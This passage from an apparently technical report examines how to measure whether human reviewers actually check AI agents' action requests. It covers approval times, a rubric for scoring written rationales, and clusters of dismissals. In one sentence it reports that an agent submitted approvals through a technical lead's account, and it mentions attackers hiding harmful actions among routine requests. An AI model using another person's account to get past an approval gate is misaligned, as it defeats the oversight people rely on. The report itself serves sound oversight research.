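| Request | Reading floor | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| File search, 10 words | 1 second | 2 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Change to a test setting, 60 words | 8 seconds | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Plan for a new feature, 300 words | 40 seconds | 45 seconds | 12 seconds |
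| Administrator access, 40 words | 5 seconds | 60 seconds | 12 seconds |

A five-second cut-off flags Reviewer A twice and never flags Reviewer B. The reading floor flags each of them once, A for the test setting and B for the plan. But A slows down for the plan and for administrator access, while B's time never changes. Only comparing approval times with length and risk shows this difference, and it would lead most people to prefer A for reviewing administrator access.

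That comparison needs a lot of data, though. Suppose a reviewer's times have a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale and length can be ignored. With 50 high-risk and 50 low-risk requests, the standard error of *c* is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, so a doubling of time (0.69) is unlikely to be chance. With five high-risk requests and 95 others, the standard error is √(1/5 + 1/95) = 0.46, and the same doubling could easily be chance. Teams whose agents rarely propose dangerous actions may need months of decisions before they can draw conclusions about one reviewer.

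Reviewers' expectations also affect approval times. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) were more willing to grant permission when an action matched what they had asked the agent to do. A reviewer may therefore spend little time on a risky action that they requested a minute earlier, so the formula should account for such requests if the log records them.

For a single decision, the reading floor is the best of the three, provided the request contains enough text. Comparing approval time with length and risk is better for judging a reviewer over time. A fixed cut-off is still useful for finding approvals too quick for a person to have read anything.

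### What test researchers know about rapid guessing

Education researchers have a similar problem with computer-based tests that don't affect anyone's grade. Some people answer without trying, so their scores are a poor measure of what they know. In 1997, Schnipke and Scrams observed that people guess rapidly as time runs out at the end of a timed test. In 2005, Wise and Kong found rapid guesses throughout low-stakes tests without time pressure, and interpreted them as a sign of low motivation.

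Their measure is called response-time effort. Researchers first set a threshold for each question, below which a person could not have read it and worked out an answer. They can base the threshold on the question's length, or on a separate early peak that guesses often form in the distribution of response times. A person's response-time effort is then

RTE = answers at or above the question's threshold / all answers.

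Someone who spends at least the threshold time on 34 of 40 questions has a response time effort (RTE) of 0.85. The same calculation works for approvals, with a minimum reading time in place of each question's threshold.

The evidence behind the measure is harder to apply to approvals. Researchers know that very fast answers are mostly guesses because they are right about as often as random ones, or about 25% of the time on four-option questions. Accuracy can't reveal unread approvals in this way because most of an agent's recommendations are sound. Showing that a floor works for approvals would require finding that the catch rate and the false rejection rate are nearly equal for decisions below it but clearly different for decisions above it.

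Test questions also have a clearer start and finish. Wise and Gao (2017) point out in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests* that response-time effort is meant for questions where people must select an answer before moving on. These conditions closely match a coding agent that stops until the user clicks a button, but not a queue of code changes that reviewers can open, leave and come back to.

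### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on very fast approvals at Cigna, a large US health insurer. Software checked each claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would cover the procedure, and sent mismatches to company doctors. If a doctor accepted the software's recommendation, Cigna refused to pay. According to internal documents, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said that it took 10 seconds to do 50 at a time, so the average probably reflects batches more than time spent on any particular claim.

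Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) described the system as code-matching software that doesn't use artificial intelligence, and emphasized that it runs after patients have been treated. In a longer reply, Cigna said that it used the system for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically paid 94% of the claims. The patient's doctor could resubmit a denied claim with a new code or appeal. Cigna also maintained that its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match.

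The two accounts differ over what counts as a review. Nobody can open a patient's file and form a medical opinion in 1.2 seconds, so the signatures can't have added an independent judgment of each case. But if the only question was whether a code appeared on a list, the software had already answered it. The times are strong evidence that the doctors weren't checking the software's recommendations, but they don't show how many denials were wrong. At least one was wrong, since an independent reviewer found that a patient's $350 vitamin D test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so counting successful appeals would miss most mistakes.

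A review time that is generous for matching a code can be too short for a complicated medical decision. Cigna dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for approving an expensive treatment in advance, according to a follow-up ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a physicians' organization. That is 200 times the average for the batch denials, yet a former medical director recalled colleagues complaining that they couldn't do a good job in four minutes. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors.

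### When a fast approval is reasonable

Alan Muney, who helped create Cigna's system, told ProPublica that some low-cost claims cost more to review than to pay. The main objection to treating fast approval as a warning sign follows the same reasoning, which also lies behind justified trust. The average saving from a check is

share of actions that are wrong × share of errors that checking catches × cost of an error.

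Suppose 0.1% of an agent's actions are wrong, checking catches 80% of the errors and each error costs $500. A check then saves 0.001 × 0.8 × $500 = $0.40 on average, but it costs $0.50 if it takes 30 seconds of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. For 200 requests a day, the reviewer would spend 100 minutes, worth $100, to save $80, so approving at a glance is the better choice here.

If an error costs $50,000, the same 50-cent check saves $40. With the other numbers unchanged, the check breaks even when an error costs $625. One can also calculate how long a check could take before it stopped being worthwhile.

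| Cost of an error | Average saving from a check | Longest worthwhile check |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $0.40 | 24 seconds |
| $5,000 | $4 | 4 minutes |
| $50,000 | $40 | 40 minutes |

The objection therefore holds only where a mistake would do little harm. A team can allow for it by applying the reading floor only to requests where a full check is worth the time it takes. Otherwise, a reviewer who handles mostly file searches will look worse than a colleague who handles mostly payments, even if both use their time well.

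The result depends heavily on numbers that few teams know. If 0.2% of actions are wrong instead of 0.1%, checking for $500 errors saves $0.80 and becomes worthwhile. If the error rate is 0.1% but a glance already catches 30% of errors, a full check adds only 50 percentage points and saves $0.25. An attacker who can influence the agent may also hide a harmful action among routine ones (tianpan.co), and then the past error rate doesn't predict whether the next request is safe. The cost of an error also has to include losses to other people.

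Experts can be both fast and right. An engineer who runs the same deployment every day may notice a wrong setting in two seconds, without reading the rest of the request. Comparing each reviewer's speed with their own usual pace helps avoid penalizing such experts, but it can't show that their quick decisions are good. Testing that requires comparing how often they catch wrong recommendations when they decide quickly and when they take longer.

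Slow approval does not prove that anyone checked. A reviewer who knows about a minimum time can wait before clicking, and someone who reads every word may still miss an error that isn't visible in the text. One of the engineers at Bashi AI found a test that had passed in the automatic run but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine. The other told Manji that review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the diff, and added little when it meant reading the diff "on its own, like a model would". Extra time alone did not protect participants in the pathology experiment, who adopted wrong advice just as often without the countdown as with it.

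## Written reasons: how to score the quality of a rationale

A written reason might show what a reviewer looked at, which approval times can't. Software can easily confirm that the reviewer entered a reason, but assessing its quality takes judgment, because a good reason has to be true, concern this particular request and support approving it. It is harder still to establish that the reason produced the decision, which is true only if the reviewer would have decided differently had the facts been different.

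A reviewer can give a good reason that played no part in the decision. Suppose a developer approves deleting a database table because the agent has been right all morning. The developer must then enter a reason on the form, so they search the code, find that nothing uses the table, and write that down.

### Reasons that people construct afterwards

Psychologists have known for decades that people give reasons that don't explain their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment, reported by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and the reasons they gave were differences between the stockings that didn't exist.

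Johansson and colleagues went further in 2005 by asking people to explain choices they hadn't made. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the pictures before asking why. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring the face they had rejected, an effect researchers call choice blindness.

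Wu repeated the experiment with written reasons. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and chose the better one, as paid workers do to produce training data for language models. On four of the 20, the page that asked for a reason displayed the rejected answer as the participant's choice. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When the page displayed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

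The reasons people gave for swapped answers matched their genuine reasons in length and writing time. Wu had blocked pasting and required a minimum length and some varied vocabulary, but these common safeguards didn't help. They can show that a person typed a reason, but not that the reason led to the choice.

These participants were judging unfamiliar text with little at stake, and an engineer who knows a production database would probably notice if the form displayed a different command. Some of the reasons also matched the participant's original answer, even though the participant never reported the swap, so written reasons can partly reflect the original decision. The experiment shows that a plausible reason is weak evidence of how someone decided, but it doesn't estimate how often reviewers at approval gates make up their reasons.

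A reason constructed after the decision can still contain useful information. If a reviewer writes that they searched the query log, someone else can check whether they did. A scoring system should therefore give most credit to claims that others can verify, and little to a reviewer's account of their own thinking.

### A rubric with five levels

The rubric below follows that principle. It is a proposal, and its levels still need testing against reviewers' catch rates.

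| Level | What the reviewer wrote |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or words that would fit any request |
| 1 | The agent's explanation, copied or paraphrased |
| 2 | A specific, relevant fact that the agent's explanation did not contain |
| 3 | A check that the reviewer made, and its result |
| 4 | A check and its result, plus a finding that would have led the reviewer to reject |

Level 4 includes everything in level 3 because a reviewer can easily write a condition without checking anything. "I would have rejected this if it were dangerous" fits any request and belongs at level 0. A specific condition is more useful because another person can ask whether the check could have found the problem. It still doesn't prove that the reviewer would have rejected the request, since people may be wrong about what they would have done.

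Suppose an agent asks to delete a table from a company's production database and explains, "This table is an unused leftover from the March migration and is safe to delete." Four reviewers approve the request and write different rationales.

| Rationale | Level |
|---|---|
| "Looks good." | 0 |
| "Unused leftover from the March migration, safe to delete." | 1 |
| "The table has 2.1 million rows and was last written to on 14 March." | 2 |
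| "I searched the last 90 days of the query log and found no reads. I would have rejected this if the monthly finance report still used the table." | 4 |

The fourth rationale would be at level 3 without its last sentence. The third rationale contains real information, since the date fits the agent's account of a March migration. But a table that nobody writes to may still be read, and the reviewer doesn't mention checking for that.

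The rubric measures how much evidence of checking a reviewer left, not whether the decision was right. Suppose an annual tax report reads the table every January, and the agent makes its request in August. All four reviewers have then made a commission error, including the one at level 4, whose search didn't go back far enough. If the table really is unused, all four decisions are correct, and "Looks good" may come from the engineer who created the table and knows its history.

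The levels are ordered, but moving from 1 to 2 may not represent the same improvement as moving from 3 to 4, so an average of 2.1 is hard to interpret. The share of high-risk approvals with rationales at level 3 or above is easier to understand. Counting only high-risk requests also avoids penalizing a reviewer who writes "fine" about a file search.

Anyone using the rubric should compare the checks that reviewers name with records of what those reviewers opened or ran. There is some evidence that such records are informative. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people select job applicants using an AI system's dashboard and measured how intensively participants verified its recommendations. Those who verified more chose better-suited applicants. This is a correlation, and more capable people may have done both, but the verification measure is based on what people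 did rather than what they remembered or chose to report.

### People, text measures and language models as scorers

Simple text measures are cheap enough to run on every rationale. One can count words, look for phrases that a reviewer uses repeatedly, and calculate overlap with the agent's explanation:

overlap = rationale's content words that the agent also used / all content words in the rationale.

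Content words exclude common words such as "the" and "was". The four samples give these results.

| Level | Words | Overlap with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0% |
| 1 | 9 | 100% |
| 2 | 14 | 25% |
| 4 | 28 | 7% |

Scoring by length ranks these four rationales correctly, but a long paraphrase of the agent's explanation would outscore them all. Measuring overlap with the explanation identifies the copied rationale but gives "Looks good" the best possible score. It also misses paraphrases such as "Nobody reads this old copy any more", which belongs at level 1 because it repeats the agent's claim, but shares no content words with the explanation. Repeated wording helps identify boilerplate, although someone who runs the same check every day may reasonably describe it in the same words.

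*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores measures of AI influence on writing based on text similarity. A more sophisticated measure that compares meaning could detect the paraphrase about the old copy. But high similarity doesn't by itself show that the reviewer failed to check, because someone who verified the agent's explanation and found it correct may use the same words.

People who know the system involved can recognize a paraphrase and judge whether a check was relevant. But at one minute per rationale, scoring 200 approvals would take more than three hours. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign that an AI's answer was accurate, and people scoring rationales could make the same mistake. Scorers shouldn't know who wrote the rationale or whether the action later caused trouble, since either could influence the score.

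Language models can read every rationale and apply the rubric at little cost. In Wu's study, two models independently classified the written reasons by whether the participant had explicitly noticed the swap, and agreed every time. Deciding which answer a reason drew on was harder. When three further models reviewed one category of those classifications, they changed 13, but only two of the three agreed on four of the changes.

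Raw agreement can be misleading when most items belong in the same category. If two scorers each assign 90% of rationales to level 0 at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In another part of Wu's study, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified whether other models had objected when told that they preferred an answer they had rejected. The two classifiers agreed in 95.8% of cases, with a kappa of 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement. For a rubric with ordered levels, a weighted kappa is better because it treats a disagreement between scores of 0 and 4 as more serious than one between 3 and 4.

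Those figures measure agreement between models, on simpler questions than the rubric's. Wu also had the models' classifications of what each reason drew on checked by hand, which changed three borderline cases out of 200. That low number may itself reflect automation bias, because a person who sees a model's label before giving their own may follow it. A better test is to have two people score a few hundred rationales separately, then compare the model's scores with theirs. The sample should include enough rationales from levels 3 and 4, which are likely to be rare.

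Model scorers may also be easy to persuade. When Wu told language models that the answer they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. Claims of thoroughness in a rationale could have a similar effect on a scorer, so they should not raise the score.

Reviewers can also have an AI write the rationale. Given the deletion request, a language model could write "I searched the query log and found no reads" without anyone having searched. That sentence is specific, doesn't copy the agent and would get a 3 from a person or a model that sees only the text. Blocking paste doesn't solve the problem, because reviewers can retype the sentence, and it also stops honest reviewers from pasting query results. AI-written text isn't always a bad sign, since a reviewer may have made the check and asked for help with the wording.

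The only reliable way to check the claim is to compare it with records made elsewhere. If the company's systems have no record of a search of the query log that day, the rationale shouldn't count as level 3 unless the reviewer can explain how they checked. A recorded search isn't conclusive, because an agent may have run it through the reviewer's account, as one did when it submitted approvals through the technical lead's account at Bashi AI.

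### Whether asking for reasons makes people check

A rationale field might also change how people decide. Psychologists have mostly studied this by making people accountable, meaning that they expect to justify what they did. When Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable professional pilots were in a simulator, the pilots' performance didn't change significantly. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

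Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students, unlike the pilots, showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Only students who were not accountable made more errors with the less reliable aid. The pilots may have had less room to improve because they are already accountable in their profession, though the difference could also come from the tasks.

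Hall (2015) notes that accountability can strengthen cognitive biases as well as weaken them, citing a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock. They concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to someone whose views they don't know. People who have already committed to a decision tend to defend it. A rationale box that appears after the reviewer clicks "approve" therefore comes too late.

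Cognitive forcing interrupts people so that they have to think before accepting a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 participants, who looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, participants saw the suggestion only after answering first, waiting 30 seconds or clicking to see it.

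When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with ordinary explanations and 48% with forcing. They answered 8% of those questions correctly with ordinary explanations and 27% with forcing, compared with 49% for people with no AI. The figures for forcing combine all three designs, so they don't show how well answering first works alone. For the whole decision, which included choosing a replacement, the rate of following wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

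Across all questions, people picked the right ingredient 56% of the time with explanations and 57% with forcing. Since accuracy improved when the AI was wrong, it must have worsened a little when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%, though this rough estimate is sensitive to sampling error. Wrong requests are much rarer at an approval gate, so a similar tradeoff could block many more sound requests than wrong ones. If 30 of 1,000 requests were wrong, raising the catch rate by 16 points would stop about five more errors, but raising the false rejection rate by five points would block about 49 more sound requests.

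Later experiments confirm that getting people to reject more advice is easier than getting them to reject the bad advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities in images with AI advice. The researchers tried a permanent warning, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, participants became more confident after deciding badly. *Who Does What?* (2026) also cites research in which cognitive forcing may have made automation bias worse.

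*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for agents. Its 214 participants were given writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider how the outcome would change if a key step were different, and some had to do both. A control group had to do neither.

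Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work more demanding. Asking both questions may have been ineffective or even harmful. Participants still found the what-if question more helpful, so reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to which questions to ask. None of the three forcing designs in Buçinca's experiment asked for written reasons or required users to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues say the experiment required the latter.

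These results favor asking a specific question before the decision over leaving a blank box for reasons after it. For the deletion request, a reviewer might have to answer "What must be true for this to be safe?" The answer, that nothing still uses the table, gives the reviewer something specific to check. However, the participants in these experiments were not approving destructive commands all day, and a question that makes reviewers think at first may get stock answers with repetition. The what-if result is also a reason for caution about level 4 of the rubric. Crediting reviewers who volunteer what would have changed their decision may be useful, but requiring everyone to do so could add work without improving their judgment.

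The agent's reasons can undermine any such question. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that people making moral decisions conformed to an AI's recommendations much more when it gave its reasoning, and about as much as they did to a human majority. An agent's explanation may both persuade the reviewer and supply the wording of the rationale. Hiding the explanation until the reviewer has answered would reduce both effects, but only where the reviewer can inspect the action without it.

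### When only rejections need a reason

Many organizations find it natural to ask for reasons when a person overrules the system. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format for recording joint work by people and agents. It describes an override as carrying a rationale and a record of what changed, and an approval as a signed decision. Reasons for overrides can show developers what the agent got wrong, but a gate that requires a reason only for rejection makes approval the easier choice.

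A reviewer who wants to minimize their own costs will reject a request when

chance that it is wrong × cost of approving a wrong request > extra cost of rejecting.

Suppose a reviewer loses ten minutes by approving a wrong request and 15 seconds by rejecting any request, because the agent has to try again. The reviewer should reject anything with more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong (15 / 600). If a rejection also requires a reason that takes 45 seconds to write, that brings the loss to a minute, and the threshold rises to 10%. The reviewer would now approve requests they think are 5% likely to be wrong, although neither the agent nor their opinion of it has changed.

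Requiring a reason for both choices adds 45 seconds to each, so the threshold returns to 2.5%. In practice, approving will still take slightly less effort, because reviewers can use the agent's explanation as a reason to approve but rarely as a reason to reject. The calculation also assumes that reviewers make this trade-off consistently. The argument is based on incentives, and an experiment could test it by randomly assigning reviewers to gates that require reasons for rejections only, for both decisions or for neither.

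Recording reasons only for rejections also undermines the measurement. Commission errors are approvals, so the log would have no rationales for the decisions that matter most.

If reviewers had to write a reason for every request, though, 200 requests a day at 45 seconds each would take two and a half hours, and most reviewers would soon resort to boilerplate. A reasonable compromise is to require a reason for both approvals and rejections of high-risk actions, and for a small random sample of the rest. For everything else, approving and rejecting should each take one click, with an optional comment for reviewers who want to tell developers what went wrong.

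## Dismissals that come in clusters

A reviewer who dismisses an agent's recommendation is disagreeing with the machine, and most dismissals are not a sign of automation bias. The reviewer may distrust the agent, be tired of its requests, or have correctly rejected bad output.

Dismissals count towards automation bias in two situations. The first is when a reviewer dismisses a warning so that the agent's action can go ahead. Suppose an agent asks to email a customer list to an outside address, and a separate scanner warns that the file contains personal data. If the reviewer closes the warning and the email goes out, they have approved the agent's action, although the log records a dismissal. The second is bulk clearing. Someone who selects forty different items and dismisses them with one click can't have judged each one. Strictly speaking, they haven't followed the agent, but they have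 decided without checking, and the same habit would let wrong actions through when they are approving items instead.

The log therefore has to record whether each dismissal blocked an action, let one through or only removed a notice from the screen. A total that mixes these is nearly meaningless as a measure of bias.

### Three kinds of cluster

Dismissals can cluster in time, by type of recommendation or by reviewer.

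| Cluster | Working definition |
|---|---|
| In time | A stretch of consecutive decisions contains more dismissals than a random order would usually produce |
| By type | A few kinds of recommendation make up a much larger share of the dismissals than of all recommendations |
| By reviewer | A few reviewers make a much larger share of the dismissals than of all decisions |

These definitions are proposals, because neither research on alerts nor research on bursts offers an established one for dismissals. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found no validated measures of workload or uninformative alerts in health records, so they devised their own. Physicists do have accepted measures of clustering in time, and *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024) lists several, including the burstiness coefficient.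 But Stadlan, Birkett and Rife (2026), in *Ratio of Quantiles Indicates Burstiness with Fewer False Negatives*, write that no burstiness metric is universally accepted.

### The burstiness coefficient

The measure goes back to Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*. Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, give it as

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ),

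where μ is the mean of the gaps between events and σ is their standard deviation. B is −1 when all the gaps are equal and about 0 when events happen at random. It approaches 1 when long quiet periods separate tight bursts.

Whether dismissals look bursty can depend on whether the gaps between them are measured in minutes or in decisions. Goh and Barabási found that emails, phone calls, library loans and print jobs all come in bursts. A reviewer who dismissed exactly every twentieth request would probably look bursty too if the gaps were measured in minutes, because requests pile up while an agent is working and stop overnight. Counting the decisions between dismissals removes this effect.

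B is also hard to interpret when there are few events. Kim and Jo show that with 10 events it can't exceed 0.5, and that random timing gives about −0.05 instead of 0. For *n* events, with *r* = σ/μ, they propose a corrected version that can reach 1 whatever the number of events:

A = (√(*n* + 1) × *r* − √(*n* − 1)) / ((√(*n* + 1) − 2) × *r* + √(*n* − 1)).

Stadlan and colleagues object that B also misses some bursty patterns for mathematical reasons and can be unreliable even with thousands of events. They instead compare the 99th percentile of the gaps with the 75th percentile and the median. This method works better for large datasets than for one reviewer's log, because ten gaps are too few to give a meaningful 99th percentile.

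### Eight dismissals in ten decisions

Suppose a reviewer makes 200 decisions and dismisses 10 requests, eight of them within 10 consecutive decisions. The dismissals are at decisions 30, 101, 102, 103, 105, 106, 107, 109, 110 and 170. If the end of the record joins up with its beginning, as in Kim and Jo's calculation, the ten gaps are 71, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 60 and 60. Their mean is 20 and their standard deviation is 28.7, so

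B = (28.7 − 20) / (28.7 + 20) ≈ 0.18.

The corrected value is 0.36. Neither number looks alarming, and a much more ordinary record can have the same B. Gaps of 100, 38, 20, 12, 8, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 2 also give 0.18, but no 10 consecutive decisions in that record contain more than four dismissals.

A more direct test compares the record with random shuffles of the same 200 decisions, 10 of which are dismissals. The analyst shuffles them several thousand times, each time recording the largest number of dismissals in any 10 consecutive decisions. The share of shuffles that equal or exceed the real record's maximum estimates how often chance alone would produce a cluster that dense.

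Here the chance is too small for shuffling to measure, but one can calculate it. There are about 2.245 × 10¹⁶ ways to place 10 dismissals among 200 decisions. For any particular stretch of 10 decisions, the number of ways to put at least eight dismissals inside it is

45 × 17,955 + 10 × 190 + 1 = 809,876,

where the three terms cover eight, nine and ten dismissals. The record contains 191 such stretches, so the probability is at most

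191 × 809,876 / (2.245 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁹,

or about one in 145 million. The true figure is lower, because overlapping stretches count some arrangements more than once.

This rules out random order, but it doesn't show that the reviewer was careless, because requests don't arrive in random order either. An agent that gets stuck may submit the same request eight times, and a careful reviewer will dismiss every copy. A careless reviewer who clears the queue before lunch leaves the same pattern. Other records can help distinguish the two.

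| Record | A faulty run sent duplicates | The reviewer cleared items unread |
|---|---|---|
| Agent run behind each request | The same for all eight | Often several different runs |
| Text and target of the requests | Nearly identical | Different |
| The two requests that the reviewer let through | Clearly unlike the other eight | Much like the other eight |
| Other reviewers' decisions on the same output | Mostly dismissals | Mixed |
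| What happened next | Nobody missed the dismissed actions | Someone had to request some of them again |

Decision times help less, since a careful reviewer can dismiss the seventh copy of a request in a second.

If the eight requests are duplicates, the log should count them as one decision. That leaves 193 decisions, including three dismissals, and no cluster. If the requests are similar but not identical, a stricter test shuffles decisions only within each agent run. If all 10 decisions in the stretch came from one run of 10 requests, every shuffle leaves eight dismissals in that stretch, so the cluster reflects a difference between runs, not the order of decisions within a run.

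Both explanations can be true at once. The agent may have sent seven duplicates, and the reviewer may have dismissed an eighth, sound request along with them. Someone should spend a few minutes reading all eight before counting the cluster against anyone.

### Overridden drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have done this kind of rereading for years. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or an unsuitable dose, and the doctor can usually override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In many of these studies, pharmacists or doctors also judged whether the overrides were appropriate, and the share they accepted ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

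| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

A high override rate can therefore reflect good or bad judgment. Raters within the same study agreed closely (kappa 0.79 to 0.97), but each study used its own criteria, so some of the variation between studies probably reflects different standards. These alerts also warn doctors about their own plans, so overriding one is more like rejecting an agent's advice than approving an agent's action despite a warning.

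Doctors who override alerts most often may be right to do so in most cases. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined eight overrides by each of the 62 primary care providers with the highest override rates for drug-interaction alerts, and found 338 of the 496 appropriate (68.2%). Overrides of alerts about kidney function were less often appropriate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, 40 of 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of them. Only 85 of 289 sampled overrides were appropriate (29.4%). But frequent overriders did only slightly worse than the others, so how often a prescriber overrode alerts was a weak indicator of whether those overrides were appropriate.

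Reviewers also handle different cases. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about a common class of painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process these drugs. Emergency staff overrode 3 of 75 alerts (4%), while rheumatologists overrode 64 of 112 (57%). Across all specialties, clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had used such a drug before and about 4% for everyone else, a figure inferred from the totals. The gap between specialties may arise because rheumatologists see more patients who already take these painkillers, so a fair comparison of reviewers requires similar requests.

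When dismissals cluster on one type of alert, they often suggest a problem with the alert itself. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* that 11 of about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides in the first half of 2023. Staff overrode one of these alerts 99% of the time. It interrupted doctors who opened a patient's medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

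The clinic's overrides also clustered in time. In April 2023, overrides of a warning about infection precautions rose sharply, mostly at one site. Interviews traced the rise to several causes. The clinic had just ended universal masking, and the warning was interrupting bedside nurses who thought that monitoring infection control wasn't their job. Many of these nurses were also new. Someone who saw only the log could easily have blamed the spike on carelessness. Some carelessness may have been involved, since Al Wahsh and colleagues didn't report whether individual overrides were appropriate.

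Comments can reveal such faults sooner. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) examined what staff typed when they overrode alerts, and report in *Cranky comments* that the comments exposed malfunctions in 26% of all active alert rules. Comments help only if staff write something useful. At the two Saudi hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, staff selected no reason for 37.7% of overrides, and 68% of the 13,461 typed entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

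Some overrides only postpone a decision. Doctors in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* overrode a blood pressure alert 742 times out of 1,243, and their most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement. The log records that intention but doesn't show whether they repeated the measurement.

Repeated clinical alerts resemble an agent's duplicate requests. Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that between a quarter and a third of their alerts repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders, but it did not clearly vary with the number of patients a clinician saw. Ignoring a repeat is often sensible, but *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can make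 overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss true alarms. A faulty agent run may therefore explain one cluster of dismissals and also cause careless dismissals later.

### Closed security alerts

Security analysts have to dismiss far more alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of one large center where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. An analyst who dismissed every alert there would be right about 99.99% of the time without catching any attacks.

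Whether mass closing is reasonable depends on the costs. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, treat each alert as a choice between escalating and closing. An analyst should escalate when the probability of an attack is at least

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack).

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, an alert merits escalation when its chance of being real is above 1/11, or about 9%. An alert with a 0.01% chance of being real would merit escalation only if a missed attack cost about 10,000 times as much as a false alarm. The ratio could be that high. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM estimate of $4.88 million for an average data breach, almost 100,000 times the cost of a $50 investigation. But many attacks never become breaches of that size, and one attack can set off many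 alerts. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their rule only in simulation, without analysts.

Analysts cope with the volume of alerts by suppressing whole categories, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. An analyst who closes an alert only because software rated it minor is following a machine's recommendation, so clearing alerts in bulk this way can itself be automation bias. It would appear in the log as a cluster of dismissals of the same alert type, but recognizing it requires a record of the severity score the analyst saw.

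Ndichu and colleagues also define an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. An approval log needs the same category for requests that expire or disappear when someone empties the queue, because counting them as dismissals would credit the reviewer with a judgment that nobody made. Another of their measures is the fall in decision quality,

ΔQ(*t*) = Q(0) − Q(*t*),

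where Q(*t*) is the analyst's accuracy after *t* hours of a shift. Calculating it requires knowing which alerts were real. With that knowledge, a team could tell whether a burst of dismissals late in the day came with worse decisions or only with worse alerts.

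## Combining the signals into one index

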